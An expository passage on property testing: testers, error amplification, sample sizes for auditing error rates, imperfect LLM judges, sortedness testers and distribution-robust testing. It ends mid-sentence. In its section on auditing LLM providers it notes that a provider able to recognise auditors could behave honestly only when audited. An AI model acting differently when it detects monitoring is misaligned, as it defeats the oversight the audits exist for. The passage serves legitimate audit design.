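# Property testing: checking a large object by reading a small part of it

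## What a property tester promises

Property testing, a field of theoretical computer science, studies randomized algorithms that read a small part of a very large object and then decide whether the object has a certain property or is far from having it. The object might be a database, a network, or the table of every answer that a program would give, and reading all of it may be slow, expensive or impossible. Because the algorithm reads only a small part, it can overlook small defects and has some chance of answering wrongly. Goldreich (2016) points out in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* that people already accept a similar trade-off whenever they estimate a frequency in a population from a random sample. Property testing extends this trade-off to properties that depend on how the entries relate to each other, such as whether a list is in order.

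### The terms, on a string of bits

An object is a function f that gives a value f(i) to each of n places. For example, a string of n bits gives a value of 0 or 1 to each position from 1 to n. A property is the set of objects that count as good. If every bit ought to be 0, the set contains only the string of n zeros. Most properties contain many objects; "sorted" is the set of all sorted lists.

The distance between two objects of the same size is the fraction of places at which they differ. The distance from an object to a property is its distance to the nearest object that has the property. For example, a string of 1,000 bits with 30 ones is at distance 0.03 from the all-zeros property, because 30 of its bits would have to change. Given a threshold epsilon, an object is epsilon-far from the property if its distance exceeds epsilon, and epsilon-close otherwise. If epsilon is 0.01, the string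 with 30 ones is epsilon-far, while a string of the same length with 7 ones is epsilon-close even though it doesn't have the property.

A query reads the object at one place that the algorithm chooses, whereas a sample is a place chosen at random. The query complexity of an algorithm is the largest number of queries it makes, as a function of n and epsilon.

A tester for the all-zeros property with epsilon at 0.01 queries 110 positions chosen uniformly at random, accepts if every answer is 0, and rejects otherwise. It always accepts the all-zeros string. If more than 1% of the bits are ones, each query returns 0 with probability below 0.99, so all 110 return 0 with probability below 0.99^110, or about 0.331. The tester therefore rejects such a string with probability at least 2/3. This calculation doesn't depend on the length n, so 110 queries are enough for a thousand bits or a trillion.

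### Why the decision has to be approximate

If a string has a single 1 at a random position among a billion zeros, it is no longer good, but an algorithm that reads q different positions finds the 1 with probability q divided by a billion. It needs about 667 million queries for a two-thirds chance of finding it. Choosing the positions cleverly does not help, because every answer is 0 until the algorithm finds the 1. Rubinfeld and Shapira (2011), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms*, make the same point about sorted lists. An algorithm that skips one entry cannot distinguish a sorted list from one that is out of order only at that entry.

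The difficulty extends beyond lone defects, and Goldreich proves it for majority, the property of having more ones than zeros. A random string with exactly half its bits equal to 1 (rounding down) just fails to have the property, and flipping one randomly chosen 0 to a 1 gives a string that just has it. An algorithm that makes q queries reads the flipped position with probability at most q/n and otherwise behaves identically on the two strings, so its probability of accepting differs between them by at most q/n. An exact decision procedure that is right two times in three needs a difference of at least one third, and hence at least n/3 queries.

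Property testing gets around this by dropping the hard cases. The tester must answer correctly on good objects and on epsilon-far objects, but it may give either answer on anything in between. Goldreich's tester for majority reads bits at random places and accepts if their average exceeds (1 − epsilon)/2. The number of bits it reads is proportional to 1/epsilon² and does not depend on n.

The 110-query tester for all zeros shows how an algorithm can behave in the region without a guarantee.

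| Share of ones in the string | Status at epsilon = 0.01 | Chance that the tester accepts | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | good | 100% | at least 2/3 |
| one in a billion | between | over 99.9999% | nothing |
| 0.1% | between | 90% | nothing |
| 0.5% | between | 58% | nothing |
| 1% | between | 33% | nothing |
| 2% | epsilon-far | 11% | at most 1/3 |
| 5% | epsilon-far | 0.4% | at most 1/3 |

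For some properties, every object that lacks the property falls in the middle region. Goldreich's example is parity, the set of n-bit strings with an even number of ones. An exact procedure must read every bit, since flipping any one of them changes the answer. For the same reason, every string is within distance 1/n of the property, so once epsilon is at least 1/n, an algorithm that accepts every string without reading a bit is a valid tester. A tester can therefore be correct and still give its user no information about the input. Before relying on one, it helps to work out what an epsilon-far object would look like and whether any exist.

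### The formal definition

Let P be a property and let T be a randomized algorithm that receives n and epsilon and can query an unknown object f. T is a tester for P if the following two conditions hold for every n and every epsilon greater than 0:

- if f is in P, then Pr[T accepts f] ≥ 2/3;
- if f is epsilon-far from P, then Pr[T rejects f] ≥ 2/3.

A tester that meets these conditions may err in both directions, which is called two-sided error. A tester has one-sided error if it meets a stronger first condition, Pr[T accepts f] = 1 for every f in P. Its only possible mistake is then to accept an object that is far from P. The all-zeros tester has one-sided error, and Goldreich's majority tester has two-sided error.

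The definition does not limit the number of queries. As Goldreich notes in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, an algorithm that reads the whole object qualifies, with zero probability of error. Researchers study how far below n the query complexity can go.

The probabilities refer to the tester's own coin tosses. Rubinfeld and Shapira stress that they involve no assumption about where the object came from, so the guarantee holds for every object. This includes an object built to defeat the tester by someone who knows the algorithm, provided that the object is fixed before the tester tosses its coins. If the answers can change in response to the queries, the definition no longer applies, because there is no single f.

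Randomness lets a tester read only a small part of the object. Suppose a deterministic algorithm reads fewer than (1 − epsilon)n places of an all-zeros string and accepts. If an adversary fills the unread places with ones, the algorithm will also accept the resulting string, which is epsilon-far from all zeros. For majority, Goldreich shows that a deterministic algorithm needs at least n/2 queries even at epsilon = 0.5.

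One-sided error can also require many more queries. A one-sided tester may reject only when the answers it has received rule out every good object. When testing for all zeros, it can reject as soon as it reads a 1. A one-sided tester for majority cannot reject after reading fewer than half the places, because even if it has found only zeros, the rest of the string could still be ones. It therefore needs a number of queries proportional to n, whereas the two-sided tester needs a number that depends only on epsilon.

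A non-adaptive tester chooses all its queries before it sees any answers, while an adaptive tester may use earlier answers to choose later queries. Both testers described so far are non-adaptive, which is practical because they can do all their reading at once.

### Making errors rarer by repetition

An error probability of 1/3 is a convention, and it is usually too high in practice. Running the tester t times with fresh random choices and taking the majority answer reduces it. On a good or an epsilon-far object, each run errs with probability at most 1/3, so on average at most a third of the runs are wrong, and the majority errs only if at least half of them are. The error falls slowly at first, to at most 0.26 with three runs and 0.21 with five, but exponentially in the long run. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected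 value, limits the error to exp(−t/18).

Taking t ≥ 18 ln(1/delta) is therefore enough to push the error probability below a chosen delta. This means 83 runs for delta = 0.01 and 249 runs for delta = 0.000001. The bound overestimates the number of runs required, but it shows that the number grows as O(log 1/delta), so each further tenfold reduction in the error probability adds about the same number of runs.

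When the tester has one-sided error, rejecting if any run rejects works better than taking the majority. A good object still always passes, and an epsilon-far object passes all t runs with probability at most (1/3)^t. Five runs are enough for delta = 0.01, and thirteen are enough for one in a million. For the all-zeros tester, thirteen runs of 110 queries make 1,430 queries.

Repetition improves delta but doesn't change epsilon. To reliably catch defects that affect less than an epsilon fraction of the places, a checker has to lower epsilon itself, and the number of queries usually grows much faster than logarithmically in 1/epsilon. Under the any-rejection rule, repetition also makes the tester more likely to reject nearly good objects. A string with 0.1% ones passes a single run of the all-zeros tester 90% of the time but passes thirteen runs only 24% of the time. Accepting such objects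 reliably requires a tolerant tester, which has to accept objects close to the property as well as those that have it.

### What an answer entitles the checker to believe

A tester with error probability delta accepts an epsilon-far object with probability at most delta. So if it accepts, either the object is within epsilon of one that has the property, or an event with probability at most delta has occurred. Acceptance gives no reason to think that the object itself has the property. For example, if the property is being all zeros, a billion-bit string with a million ones is wrong in only 0.1% of its positions, so a tester with epsilon = 0.01 need not reject it.

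The probability that an accepted object is far differs from delta because it also depends on what kinds of objects are tested. Suppose one string in a hundred is good and the other 99 are just over the epsilon threshold. A one-sided tester that errs on far strings a third of the time accepts the good string and about 33 of the far ones, so nearly all of the accepted strings are far. If delta is one in a million instead, the expected number of far strings accepted drops to about 0.0001. A small delta is therefore worth the modest number of extra queries when bad objects are common.

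If a one-sided tester rejects an object, the object certainly lacks the property, and the all-zeros tester can show the 1 it found as proof. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, allow for testers that output such evidence as a certificate that others can verify. A two-sided tester's rejection is only probabilistic evidence that the object lacks the property. Neither kind of rejection establishes that the object is far from having it. For example, the all-zeros tester rejects a string with 0.5% ones 42% of the time, even though that string is epsilon-close to all zeros.

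Whether this guarantee is good enough depends on the use. Goldreich and colleagues imagine a designer whose good designs correspond to a certain kind of graph, and who can repair a bad design later at a cost proportional to the number of edges changed. The tester accepts every good design and probably rejects those that would cost a lot to repair. It can also accept flawed designs that need only small repairs. Goldreich adds the case of using a tester as a first pass, running an exact but slower procedure only if the tester accepts. This saves work when far objects are not very rare. In some applications, every object is either good or far, so "accept" does mean "probably good". That stronger conclusion relies on outside knowledge about the objects, which the tester's answers cannot supply.

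### Origins in program checking

The definition of property testing grew out of the question of how a user can trust a complicated program that is supposed to compute some function. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed checking a program's output on the input at hand. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld then developed self-testing, which MIT's course handout *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* describes as convincing yourself that a program is correct on most inputs. Many self-testers first check that the program has some property of the function it should compute, such as linearity, and then check that it computes that function. The first step is already property testing, since it checks whether the program is close to any member of a class. Rubinfeld and Sudan (1996), in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications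 to Program Testing*, isolated the idea and gave the first general definition, for functions that the tester can query, with distance measured as the fraction of inputs on which two functions disagree. Goldreich and colleagues extended the definition to graphs and other combinatorial objects, to testers that receive only random samples, and to distances that give some inputs more weight than others. They also studied testing as a computational problem in its own right, whereas earlier work had used it as a tool for checking programs and for building proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few places.

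## Checking an error rate with a uniform random sample

The simplest kind of audit uses the all-zeros tester. Each bit stands for an item, such as an invoice, a training example or a chatbot's answer, and is 1 if the item is bad. The property is "no bad items". Repairing the collection means replacing exactly its bad items, so its distance from the property equals its error rate.

### How many items to draw

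Suppose a fraction epsilon of the items is bad. By the same reasoning as for the 110-query tester, q independent draws miss every bad item with probability (1 − epsilon)^q. Setting this equal to the allowed error probability delta and taking logarithms gives

q = ln(delta) / ln(1 − epsilon),

rounded up. For small epsilon the result is close to ln(1/delta)/epsilon, which is about 3/epsilon when delta is 0.05.

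| Error rate to detect | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Checking for an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many draws, whereas moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same 29, 299 and 2,995 as its counts of failure-free trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs, so other methods are needed when that many runs are impractical.

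As with the all-zeros tester, the required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the collection, because the chance of drawing a bad item depends only on the fraction of items that are bad. Drawing without replacement helps slightly in a small collection. With 10 bad items among 1,000, a sample of 299 different items misses all ten only 2.8% of the time. But the number of bad items that can go undetected grows with the collection. An error rate just under 1% means fewer than 10 bad items in a thousand but nearly 10 million in a billion, so an auditor who cares about the total number of bad items has to lower epsilon as the collection grows.

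### Why about 1/epsilon queries are unavoidable

Choosing the items more cleverly cannot reduce the number of queries below the order of 1/epsilon. *A basic lower bound for property testing* (Fischer, 2024) proves this for every non-trivial property, meaning one that some objects have and others are at some fixed distance alpha from having. When epsilon is below alpha, a tester needs at least about alpha/(3·epsilon) queries. The bound does not apply to parity because no string is far from having the required parity.

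The proof starts with an object U at distance at least alpha from the property. Let V be the object with the property that is nearest to U, and let D be the set of places where U and V differ, so D contains at least alpha·n places. We damage V by choosing l places in D, with l just above epsilon·n, and giving them the values they have in U. The damaged object is at distance exactly l/n from the property, because if it were any closer, some object with the property would be nearer to U than V is. A tester must therefore accept V and reject every object damaged in this way, each with probability at least 2/3.

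If the tester makes q queries when run on V, its probabilities of reading each place in D sum to at most q. The l places it is least likely to read therefore have probabilities that sum to at most q·l/|D|, where |D| is the number of places in D. We put the damage in those l places. As in the proof for majority, even an adaptive tester behaves identically on the two objects until it reads a place where they differ. Its probability of accepting therefore differs by at most q·l/|D| between them. Since this difference must be at least 1/3, q is at least |D|/(3l), or about alpha/(3·epsilon).

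For the all-zeros property, U can be the string of all ones, so alpha is 1. At epsilon = 0.01 the bound is about 33 queries, and the tester uses 110. A better tester might reduce the constant factor, but it could not improve the dependence on 1/epsilon.

### Detecting a rate and estimating it

The counts in the table are enough to detect an error rate above epsilon, but estimating an unknown rate to within epsilon can take far more draws. *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proves that this requires on the order of (1/epsilon²)·log(1/delta) samples in the worst case, even when each value is 0 or 1 and the algorithm is adaptive. Averaging a uniform sample matches this bound up to a constant factor. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 draws are enough to estimate any rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For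 a tenth of a point, the same calculation gives over 1.8 million.

The hard case in the proof is an error rate near one half. Suppose the true rate is either 1/2 + epsilon or 1/2 − epsilon. The expected number of bad items in q draws differs between the two cases by 2·epsilon·q, while chance moves the count by about √q/2 in either case. The difference is large enough to detect over the chance variation only once q is on the order of 1/epsilon².

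Estimating a low error rate takes fewer draws because the number of errors in the sample varies less. By the normal approximation, measuring a rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 38,000 draws, compared with 960,000 for a rate near one half. But 38,000 is still more than ten times the 2,995 draws needed to detect a rate of 0.1%.

### What a sample with no errors permits one to claim

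An auditor who has drawn q items and found none bad can use the formula to find which error rates would make that result unlikely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, solves (1 − p)^q = 0.05 to get an upper 95% confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/q). For more than about 30 draws, this is close to 3/q, which is known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now expect it when a trial has recorded no cases of a particular side effect.

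For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a collection for testing chatbots, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. The auditor can say that either the harm rate on such requests is below 0.57%, or the sample produced a result that had at most a 5% chance of occurring. As with any tester's acceptance, the probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

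Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change beliefs about a harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean answers shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A clean run of that size therefore can't support a developer's claim to have halved a rare harm.

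The limit also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the population the claim is about. Requests written to provoke harmful answers are not a random sample of ordinary use, and a list with many near-copies of one request contains fewer independent trials than it has entries. One error in 299 draws raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the error still counts after that item is repaired.

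### Imperfect judges

So far we have assumed that the auditor recognises every bad item. If the auditor, whether a person or a program, catches only a fraction s of the bad items and never flags a good one, each draw exposes an error with probability s·epsilon. The number of draws needed becomes ln(delta)/ln(1 − s·epsilon), roughly 1/s times as many as before. At an error rate of 1%, an auditor who catches half the bad items needs 598 draws instead of 299.

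If s is unknown, a clean result gives no bound on the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The rule of three would have put the defect rate below 3%. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the company had set the final check to fail only on crashes and a few hard-coded conditions, so s was zero by design for most quality defects. Human reviewers also miss defects. When two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

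False alarms bring a different difficulty. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of good items and the true error rate is p, the share of items it flags is f + (s − f)·p. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f),

which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. Take s = 0.8, f = 0.05 and a true error rate of 1%. The judge flags 5.75% of the items, most of them good. If the auditor believes that f is 0.04, the corrected estimate is 2.3%, and if the auditor believes that it is 0.06, the estimate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(s − f)², so that with a weak judge the corrected figure can be less accurate than the raw one.

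*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures s and f on a small set of items with human labels, then applies the judge to a much larger set. It lowers the passing threshold to allow for the uncertainty in both measurements. This limits the chance of certifying a bad model, but it can require many human labels when errors are rare. With the judge just described and a target error rate of 1%, the paper's formula implies that a flawless model would fail more often than not if the human-labelled set contained 1,000 good items, however many items the judge labelled. Reliable human reviewers could certify the same model by reading 299 answers and finding no errors.

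The judge can still save work as a filter. If a person reviews everything it flags and dismisses the false alarms, the effective f is zero and 373 draws are enough. The reviewer would have about 19 false flags to read.

### Auditing a provider that sometimes cheats

Companies that sell access to a language model could secretly run a cheaper model, use less precise arithmetic or bill for tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) that the model never produced. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose random audits to catch them in *IMMACULATE*. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer and, after receiving an answer, demands a proof of how the provider computed it. The proof compares the scores from which the deployed model picked each token with those of a full-precision reference model, and the auditor flags the answer if too many differ by a large amount. Producing the proof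 takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, so checking every request is impractical.

Their main example assumes that the provider cheats on 10% of requests and that auditing one of those requests catches the cheating only 1% of the time. Each audit then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. The formula gives 2,995 audits for 95% confidence, which they round to 3,000, even if the provider answers billions of requests a day. In their experiments, audits caught less precise arithmetic in 1.3% to 10.3% of cases and a substituted model in at least 42%. At a catch rate of 42%, 70 audits would be enough.

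In this calculation, one flag is enough to reject a provider, so false alarms must be very rare. Guo and colleagues estimate a rate below one in 100,000 per audit. At that upper limit, an honest provider audited 3,000 times a day would still be falsely flagged about 11 times a year. They therefore tolerate up to three flags a day, which reduces the daily chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider to less than one in ten million, but also reduces the daily chance of catching the cheating provider from 95% to about 35%. A provider that keeps cheating at the same rate has about a two in a million chance of escaping for 30 days. Catching it within a day with 95% confidence would take about 7,750 audits.

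The false-alarm estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in their experiments, but they tested only thousands of requests. They obtained the figure of one in 100,000 by fitting a statistical model to the extreme values. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without a false alarm would alone show only that the rate is below 0.1%. At 0.1%, an honest provider would get as many flags as the cheating one in their example. The scheme also works only if the provider cannot recognise the auditor, since otherwise it could answer audited requests honestly and cheat on the rest.

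### Choosing the unit

An error rate depends on what the auditor counts as one item. If every 500-token answer contains one wrong token, the error rate is 0.2% per token and 100% per answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, an auditor needs 4,279 randomly chosen users or 29,956 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, but reviewing a user's whole week involves much more reading than reviewing one message.

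Counting smaller units makes an error-free result look stronger. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms among 20 components, which puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 13.9%. Splitting the same results into 54 finer units lowers the limit to 5.4%, but this is justified only if the finer units behave independently. If an auditor reads 1,000 transcripts of 20 answers each and finds no errors, treating these as 20,000 independent answers would put the error rate below 0.015%. But if every answer is bad in 0.2% of transcripts and none are bad in the rest, then 0.2% of all answers are bad and the auditor still has a 13.5% chance of seeing none. The safe count is the number of units drawn independently, in this case 1,000 transcripts.

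The unit also has to be large enough to contain the fault. In one of the ordering chatbot's test conversations, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order. A judge who sees only the final reply can't tell whether confirming was a mistake.

### Why uniform sampling is the best choice here

Shuffling a fixed collection of items changes neither its error rate nor whether it has the property "no bad items", so a tester that works on every collection also works on a shuffled one. After a random shuffle, any q different places that the tester reads contain a uniform random sample of q items, however it chooses them. A uniform sample therefore gives as good a worst-case guarantee as any other way of choosing q places, provided the auditor has no advance information about which items are likely to be bad.

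Goldreich extends the majority tester to every property of bit strings that depends only on the number of ones, still with O(1/epsilon²) queries. The tester estimates the share of ones and accepts if the estimate is within epsilon/2 of a share the property allows. Sortedness depends on the position of each value, so a tester for it can benefit from choosing its queries by position.

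## Choosing where to look and how to measure distance

A list of numbers is sorted if no entry is larger than a later one. Its distance from being sorted is the fraction of entries outside the longest subsequence that is already in order, because each of those entries can be changed to match the nearest entry in the subsequence. For example, 1, 2, 9, 3, 4 is at distance 1/5, because changing the 9 to a 3 sorts the list.

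### Two tests that fail

In *Spot-Checkers* (1999), Ergün, Kannan and colleagues looked for a fast way to check the output of a sorting program. The natural test reads two entries and rejects if the earlier one is larger, so a sorted list always passes. Choosing which pairs to read is difficult, and the two obvious methods both fail.

One way to test whether a list is sorted is to pick a random position and compare its entry with the next. Consider the list n/2+1, …, n, 1, …, n/2, which is a sorted list with its halves swapped. Half of its entries have to change to make it sorted, but only one pair of neighbours is out of order. The tester is unlikely to find that pair unless it reads a large part of the list.

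The other is to compare the entries at two random positions. This detects the swapped halves about half the time, but it fails on 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …. Half of these entries must also change, because an ordered subsequence can keep only one from each swapped pair, but two random positions hold a swapped pair with probability 1/(n − 1). Reading a random sample and comparing all its entries with each other helps, because s entries form about s²/2 pairs. Rubinfeld points out in *Monotonicity testing* that the sample must still contain on the order of √n entries. For a list of a million entries, a two-thirds chance of finding a swapped pair requires a sample of about 1,480.

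Running both tests doesn't solve the problem. Divide a sorted list of a million entries into blocks of 2,000 and swap the two halves of every block. Half the entries are again out of place, but comparing two neighbours finds an error only 0.05% of the time, and comparing a random pair only 0.1%. The out-of-order pairs are all less than 2,000 positions apart, and most are at least several hundred apart. Neither test often compares entries at those distances.

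### The binary-search tester

Ergün and colleagues give a simple tester that works on all these lists. It uses binary search, the usual way to look up a value in a sorted list. A binary search reads the middle entry, continues in the left half if the value it wants is smaller or in the right half if it is larger, and repeats this until it finds the value or runs out of entries. The tester works as follows:

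1. Pick a position i uniformly at random and read its entry.
2. Do a binary search for that value.
3. Reject if the search does not end at position i.
4. Otherwise start again with a new random position, and accept once a set number of searches have succeeded.

If values repeat, the tester breaks ties by position, so that the earlier of two equal entries counts as smaller.

In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7, a search for 4 starts at the middle entry, 3. Since 4 is larger, the search goes right and misses the 4, which is in third place. The searches for 2 and 6 also fail, while those for 1, 3, 5 and 7 succeed. These four values are in increasing order, so changing only the other three can sort the list.

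In any list, the entries whose searches succeed are in order. Suppose the searches for the entries at positions i and j both succeed, with i before j. Both searches begin at the same middle position and follow the same path until they separate at some position k. The search for the entry at i either stops at k or goes left, so that entry is no larger than the one at k. Likewise, the entry at j is no smaller than the one at k. At most one of the two searches can stop at k, so the entry at i is smaller than the entry at j.

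Changing only the entries whose searches fail is therefore enough to sort the list. If the list is epsilon-far from sorted, more than an epsilon fraction of its entries have failing searches, so the tester only has to find one of them in a uniform random sample. For epsilon = 1% and 95% confidence, this takes 299 searches. Each search in a list of a million reads at most 20 entries, because 2^20 is just over a million, so the tester makes about 6,000 reads. Many searches share their early steps, so a tester that stores what it has read needs only about 3,200 different entries of a sorted list. Without storage, a list of a billion entries takes only about 9,000 reads.

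The table gives the chance that a single trial finds an error in each of the three bad lists, with a million entries.

| List | Neighbouring pair | Random pair | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| two halves swapped | 0.0001% | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, … | 50% | 0.0001% | at least 50% |
| halves swapped in blocks of 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | at least 50% |

The number of reads grows as log n/epsilon, and the dependence on log n is unavoidable. Ergün and colleagues prove this for testers that only compare entries, using lists like the one with swapped blocks. A comparison exposes such a list only if the distance between the two positions suits the size of the blocks. There are about log n scales of distance, so a tester that makes far fewer than log n comparisons must miss some, and a list whose errors are all at those scales will usually pass. *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity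 on the Line* (Belovs, 2018) settles the exact order of growth as log(epsilon·n)/epsilon, even for adaptive testers with two-sided error.

These bounds are for the worst case over all lists of length n. In *Parameterized Property Testing of Functions*, Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Varma show that O(log r/epsilon) queries are enough for a list with at most r distinct values, however long it is. Testing a database column that contains only eight different status codes therefore takes far fewer queries than testing a column of timestamps.

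### Samples or queries, adaptive or not

The binary-search tester must be able to read any entry it chooses, but a checker may have only a random extract from a database. Testing sortedness at a fixed epsilon takes on the order of √n samples if the tester sees random entries and their positions, compared with log n queries if it chooses which entries to read. Goldreich and Ron (2015), in *On Sample-Based Testers*, show that certain kinds of query tester can be converted into sample-based ones, which use only random samples. A checker can also collect samples before deciding which property to test.

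The binary-search tester can be made nonadaptive, meaning that all its queries are fixed in advance. In an ordinary binary search, each step depends on the last answer. But only one route leads to position i, and the tester can work it out from i alone. It can therefore request every entry on that route at once, check that each comparison points toward position i, and make the same decisions as before.

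Raskhodnikova, in *Sublinear Algorithms*, describes another non-adaptive tester, which checks random pairs of positions from a fixed set of at most n·log n pairs. The set links any two positions either directly or through one position between them. If neither of two entries belongs to an out-of-order pair in the set, the two are in order, because they are linked directly or each is in order with the entry that links them. At epsilon = 1%, testing a million entries takes about 8,000 pairs for a two-thirds chance of rejection, compared with 110 binary searches. But the same argument also covers other properties, such as a series of measurements never changing by more than a fixed amount per step.

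When every answer is 0 or 1, a non-adaptive tester can simulate any adaptive tester that makes q queries by making every query the adaptive one might make. This can take up to about 2^q queries, so giving up adaptivity adds few queries only when q is small or the queries have a convenient structure.

### Deciding which errors matter more

A distance measure can also give some places more weight than others. Suppose 1,000 entries in a list of a million are out of place, and those entries receive half of all lookups. By the usual measure, the list is at distance at most 0.1% from sorted, but up to half of the lookups could go wrong. To account for how often each place is used, let D be a probability distribution over the places, and define the distance between two objects f and g as the probability that f(x) and g(x) differ when x is drawn from D. The usual distance is the case where D is uniform.

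A tester is distribution-free if it works for every distribution D without knowing D. It can draw samples from D and query f anywhere. The binary-search tester becomes distribution-free if it draws position i from D. The entries whose searches succeed are still in order, so if the list is epsilon-far under D, the entries whose searches fail have total probability above epsilon. An auditor who runs 299 searches on randomly chosen lookups therefore gets the same guarantee, except that epsilon is now a share of lookups.

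Knowing D can reduce the number of queries further. *Information theory in property testing and monotonicity testing in higher dimension* (Ailon and Chazelle, 2006) gives a tester for lists that makes O(H/epsilon) queries on average. H is the entropy of D, which is the average of log2(1/p) over entries drawn from D, where p is the probability of each entry. If all lookups fall evenly on 1,000 of the million entries, H is about 10, compared with about 20 if they fall evenly on all million. The tester compares a random entry with others in ranges around it whose probability doubles at each step, so an entry with a large share of the probability needs few comparisons.

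Many other properties take far more queries to test when D is unknown. One example is monotonicity, for functions that take n inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. Such a function is monotone if switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Testing this takes about √n queries if D is uniform, but a number exponential in n if D is unknown. Verifying that D is uniform also takes exponentially many samples.

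### Testers that can abstain

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, propose a compromise that they call distribution-robust testing. The designer specifies a class of distributions for which the tester must give an answer. On any other distribution, the tester may answer "abstain". Whatever the actual distribution D, the tester must meet three conditions with high probability:

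- **Completeness:** if f has the property, the tester accepts or abstains.
- **Soundness:** if f is epsilon-far from the property under D, the tester rejects or abstains.
- **Assertiveness:** if D belongs to the specified class, the tester does not abstain.

Without the third condition, a tester could meet the definition by always abstaining. The tester does not have to detect every unexpected distribution, and it may accept or reject under one if its answer is correct.

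Most of their testers start from a weaker kind, which they call picky. When the class of distributions contains only D*, a picky tester has to accept a function with the property only if D is D*, but it must reject any function that is far from having the property under D. For conjunctions, which return 1 exactly when a fixed set of conditions all hold, a picky tester can use learning. It first finds a conjunction h that would closely match f if f were a conjunction and the inputs were uniform. It then compares f with h on random inputs from D. If f is far from every conjunction under D, it is also far from h, so the comparison detects this whatever D is.

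To make a picky tester robust, the checker runs it several times on inputs from D and several times on self-generated inputs from D*. If it accepts about equally often in both, the checker reports the majority answer, and otherwise abstains. This meets all three conditions:

- If f has the property, the runs on D* mostly accept, so the final answer cannot be "reject".
- If f is far under D, the runs on D mostly reject, so the final answer cannot be "accept".
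- If D is D*, the two sets of runs are identical experiments and will rarely disagree enough to cause an abstention.

The next table compares how much testers must read when the assumed distribution is uniform. It gives orders of growth and omits logarithmic factors, except where log n is the main term, and the dependence on epsilon, except in the first row.

| Property and access | Uniform D assumed | Distribution-robust | Distribution-free |
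|---|---|---|---|
| conjunctions, adaptive queries | 1/epsilon | 1/epsilon | n^(1/3) |
| conjunctions, samples only | log n | log n | n |
| monotone functions, non-adaptive queries | √n | between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n), up to constants in the exponent | exponential in n |

For conjunctions, then, protecting against a wrong assumption requires almost no extra queries. The companion paper *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) reports a smaller reduction in queries for halfspaces, functions that return 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold. A robust tester for halfspaces needs at most about n^(2/3) queries, while a distribution-free one needs about n.

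Monotonicity is much harder to test. Chen and colleagues prove that every non-adaptive robust tester needs a number of queries exponential in about n^(1/4). In their proof, the violations lie in a few small regions that D visits often but uniformly random inputs almost never reach. The tester may abstain in this case instead of giving the right answer, but even detecting that something is wrong takes exponentially many queries. It is not known whether an adaptive tester could succeed with a number of queries polynomial in n.

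The value of a robust tester depends on how closely the assumed distribution matches the real one. If the assumed distribution is uniform and real inputs are far from uniform, the tester may abstain every time. Its user then learns nothing about the function, though this is better than a confident wrong answer. Assuming a broader class of distributions reduces the risk. Chen and colleagues do this for monotone functions by allowing every distribution in which the inputs are independent of each other.

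### Functions that are rarely 1

Under the uniform distribution, a function that rarely returns 1 is close to the function that always returns 0. Suppose an alarm has 40 yes-or-no inputs and should go off only when 20 particular conditions all hold. A correct alarm goes off for about a million of the trillion possible input combinations. An alarm that never goes off also counts as a conjunction, because its conditions could contradict each other, so a conjunction tester with epsilon = 0.01 may accept any alarm that goes off this rarely, whatever its pattern.

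Relative-error testing, which *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) introduced, measures the distance from f to g as

(number of inputs where f and g differ) / (number of inputs where f equals 1).

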